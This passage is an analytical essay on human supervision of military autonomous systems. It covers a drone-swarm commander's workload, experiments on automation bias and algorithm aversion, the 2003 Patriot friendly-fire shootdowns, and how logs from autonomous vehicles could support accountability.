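Researchers studied the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset and directed drones and ground robots through a mock town. On the main days of the trial, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from signs such as heart rate, breathing and speech. It reached overload in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

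The result is impressive, but several features of the trial made the commander's job easier than it would be in a war:

- Only two people served as commander. Both had helped to develop the system, and they had been on the project since 2017.
- Printed tags stood in for enemies and noncombatants, so the robots never had to tell real people apart.
- Other staff watched for safety problems and changed the drones' batteries.
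- The largest swarm, with 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, had both commanders working together.

The researchers also could not measure visual workload, because the eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used an average from a model of a different task. This is a serious omission for someone who receives most of his information through a headset.

The commander usually directed groups. He might order a survey of a building, and software would choose suitable vehicles. The trial is therefore good evidence that an expert can direct a large swarm, but it did not test whether he would notice that one vehicle in a hundred was about to attack the wrong target. However, Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research on ground robots, the operator's workload grew with the number of robots, and overall performance often fell.

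When vehicles refer decisions to a person, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on their number. If *n* vehicles each refer *r* decisions an hour, and each decision takes *t* hours, the person can keep up only if:

n × r × t ≤ 1

If 100 vehicles each send the commander a request for a decision every two hours, and he needs two minutes to judge each one, he has 100 minutes of work every hour. He could keep up with at most 60 vehicles, and with fewer in practice, because requests tend to arrive together when fighting starts. If he takes on all 100, he has to cut the time for each decision to 72 seconds or let requests expire.

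### Following and rejecting machine advice

Even with enough time, people may rely on automated advice more than its quality justifies (automation bias), or reject it even when there is evidence that it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

Kahn and colleagues tested both in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from a nine-country experiment reported in *Bending the Automation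 Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians. The paper gives two sets of figures for this, 14% against 23% and 6.5% against 11.6%, but the cadets' rate is roughly 40% lower in both. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both. In the easier rounds, where people could have checked the answer themselves, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

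A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, before anyone gave them advice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. If the cadets resisted it mainly because of their skill, practice at recognising ships might help a vehicle's operator more than a course on AI. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

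*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack risked heavy collateral damage, but less when the system explained its recommendations. Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre found that people in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force may not consider a decision aid's data at all.

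People may behave differently in an experiment, where they know that researchers are watching and nobody is waiting for a list of targets. In the comments on Schneier's (2026) *AI for Military Support*, a blog post about the Israeli study, a reader contrasts the study's findings with reports from Gaza that operators approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably incorrect. If they are right, the experimental findings conflict less with what happened in the war, but people may still behave differently under wartime pressure.

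Aversion to the machine's advice is the safer error when the machine recommends an attack, because it protects civilians, but it endangers them when the machine recommends holding fire.

People can become worse at supervising a machine as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose an operator catches 80% of the mistakes of a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, but only 30% of the mistakes of one that is wrong 1% of the time. After the operator's corrections, 2% of the first classifier's identifications are still wrong, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The commander should still prefer the second classifier, but he should not assume that the person watching it makes much difference.

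People can follow advice without feeling less responsible for the result. Kahn and colleagues measured whether people changed their answers, not how responsible they felt. One cadet who follows the machine may still regard a wrong answer as entirely his own mistake, while another may feel that the machine made the decision and so have less reason to ask for a second look. Researchers could extend the experiment by asking people how responsible they feel for each wrong identification, and by comparing advice from an AI with the same advice from a human analyst. A navy would learn more from this than from a record like the one Arkin's responsibility advisor keeps, which shows that an officer accepted responsibility but not whether he felt it when he had to act.

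### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile killed the two crew of a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. On 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The Patriot system had labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes army and navy air defence incidents among its three case studies of people relying too heavily on automation.

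The Tornado case shows how much other people had decided before the crew saw anything on their screen. British investigators identified a series of contributing factors:

| Where | What contributed to the loss |
|---|---|
| Design | The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Doctrine | The crew could fire in self-defence, and the firing doctrine favoured engaging early |
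| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Deployment | The battery was operating without its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States |
| Aircraft | The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed |
| Crew | They had about a minute to decide, and fired |

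The last cause was the crew's decision to launch when they could have waited. The investigators thought that, had the crew done so, the aircraft's path would have changed and the system would probably have relabelled it. But a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them in that time, and they did what they had been trained to do. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the people who wrote the criteria, the doctrine and the training. An inquiry limited to the minute before launch would have held only the crew responsible.

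Spreading responsibility over six factors can also leave everyone with too little blame, because each contribution looks minor. The factors were dangerous mainly in combination. Broad criteria matter less if a crew can ask headquarters what is flying nearby, and a battery without communications is less dangerous if its software raises few false alarms. Nobody working on the criteria in peacetime could have known that this battery would lack a communications link in March 2003. The commanders who sent it into airspace full of friendly aircraft were better placed to see how the weaknesses would combine, and they should answer for that decision.

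The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later pointed to the scale of the operation. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 Patriot units, so the system had millions of opportunities to mislabel a friendly aircraft. Even a very small error rate could be expected to kill someone. Planners could have worked this out before the war, using the same arithmetic as for the 200 missions.

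The second shootdown came ten days after the first, which raises the question of who could have stopped the batteries in the meantime. Turning them all off would have been reckless, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at coalition forces. A commander with authority over the whole operation could instead have required confirmation from headquarters before batteries fired on targets with certain labels, or kept friendly aircraft out of range of batteries without a link.

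Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her account because an approaching missile leaves no time for an elaborate process. A vehicle out of contact is similar in that people make the decisive choices long before the attack, through software, doctrine and orders, so an inquiry has to look for them there.

### What logs can recover

After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's own recordings were the best evidence of what had gone wrong. The crew had reported an aircraft descending towards them, but the recordings showed it climbing and sending a type of identification code that airliners use. Without the recordings, investigators would have had to rely on the memories of a frightened crew. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion and claim that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner. That claim goes a little too far,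 since the system only supplied accurate data from which people could have identified the aircraft.

A good log could show which goal an autonomous vehicle was carrying out, what its sensors picked up, how it labelled each contact, which constraints it tested and when it fired. The 2020 Naval Postgraduate School report recommends assessing mission logs to learn lessons and improve the vehicles. That requires the vehicle to keep the raw sonar recording as well as the label. Investigators who have only the entry "minelayer, 99% certain" can see what the software concluded, but they can't find out that the vessel was a trawler.

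Even a complete log does not record what the commander understood when he signed the order, or what intelligence staff knew and failed to pass on. Reviewers need the records of all six targeting phases, including overruled objections.

The log may not show that anything went wrong, either. Ekelhof notes that after an air strike, assessors often cannot reach the site and can confirm only that the bomb hit. The vehicle that sank the trawler would likewise report a successful attack on a minelayer. To discover the mistake, reviewers have to compare the log with outside evidence, such as reports of missing fishing boats, distress calls and survivors' accounts. If they wait for complaints, many breaches will go undetected.

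The hardest case is a vehicle that never comes back. Suppose that 190 of 200 vehicles return and their logs show one breach. A reported rate of one in 190 would leave out the ten lost vehicles, any number of which may have breached their limits, so the true rate is between 0.5% and 5.5%. The lost vehicles may well have done worse than the others, since a fault that makes a vehicle attack the wrong ship could also make it hit a rock.

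A vehicle cannot send its whole log home by sound. A sonar with 32 hydrophones, each taking 50,000 two-byte samples a second, produces about 1.1 terabytes in four days. An acoustic link that carries 1,000 bits a second would take about 280 years to send that much data. The vehicle can still send a summary. Five goals with three possible outcomes each give 243 combinations, which fit in a single byte. Investigators could use that byte to reconstruct the vehicle's route through the search-and-sample order. They would learn that the vehicle reported success in Area A, but not whether the report was true.

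For armed missions, the vehicle could also release a small recorder that sinks to the seabed or floats up some days later. An enemy might find it, so its contents would have to be encrypted. The commander could then add a constraint, which the vehicle can test as true or false, forbidding any attack unless the recorder is working and has stored the evidence for the target.

If nothing comes back, investigators still have the signed order, the rehearsals, the test reports, the intelligence, and an identical copy of the software ashore. They can feed recordings of trawlers into that copy to see how it labels them. This may show that the vehicle was likely to make the mistake, but not that it did. The commander can explain why he sent the vehicle, what risk he accepted, and why he thought the evidence would survive.
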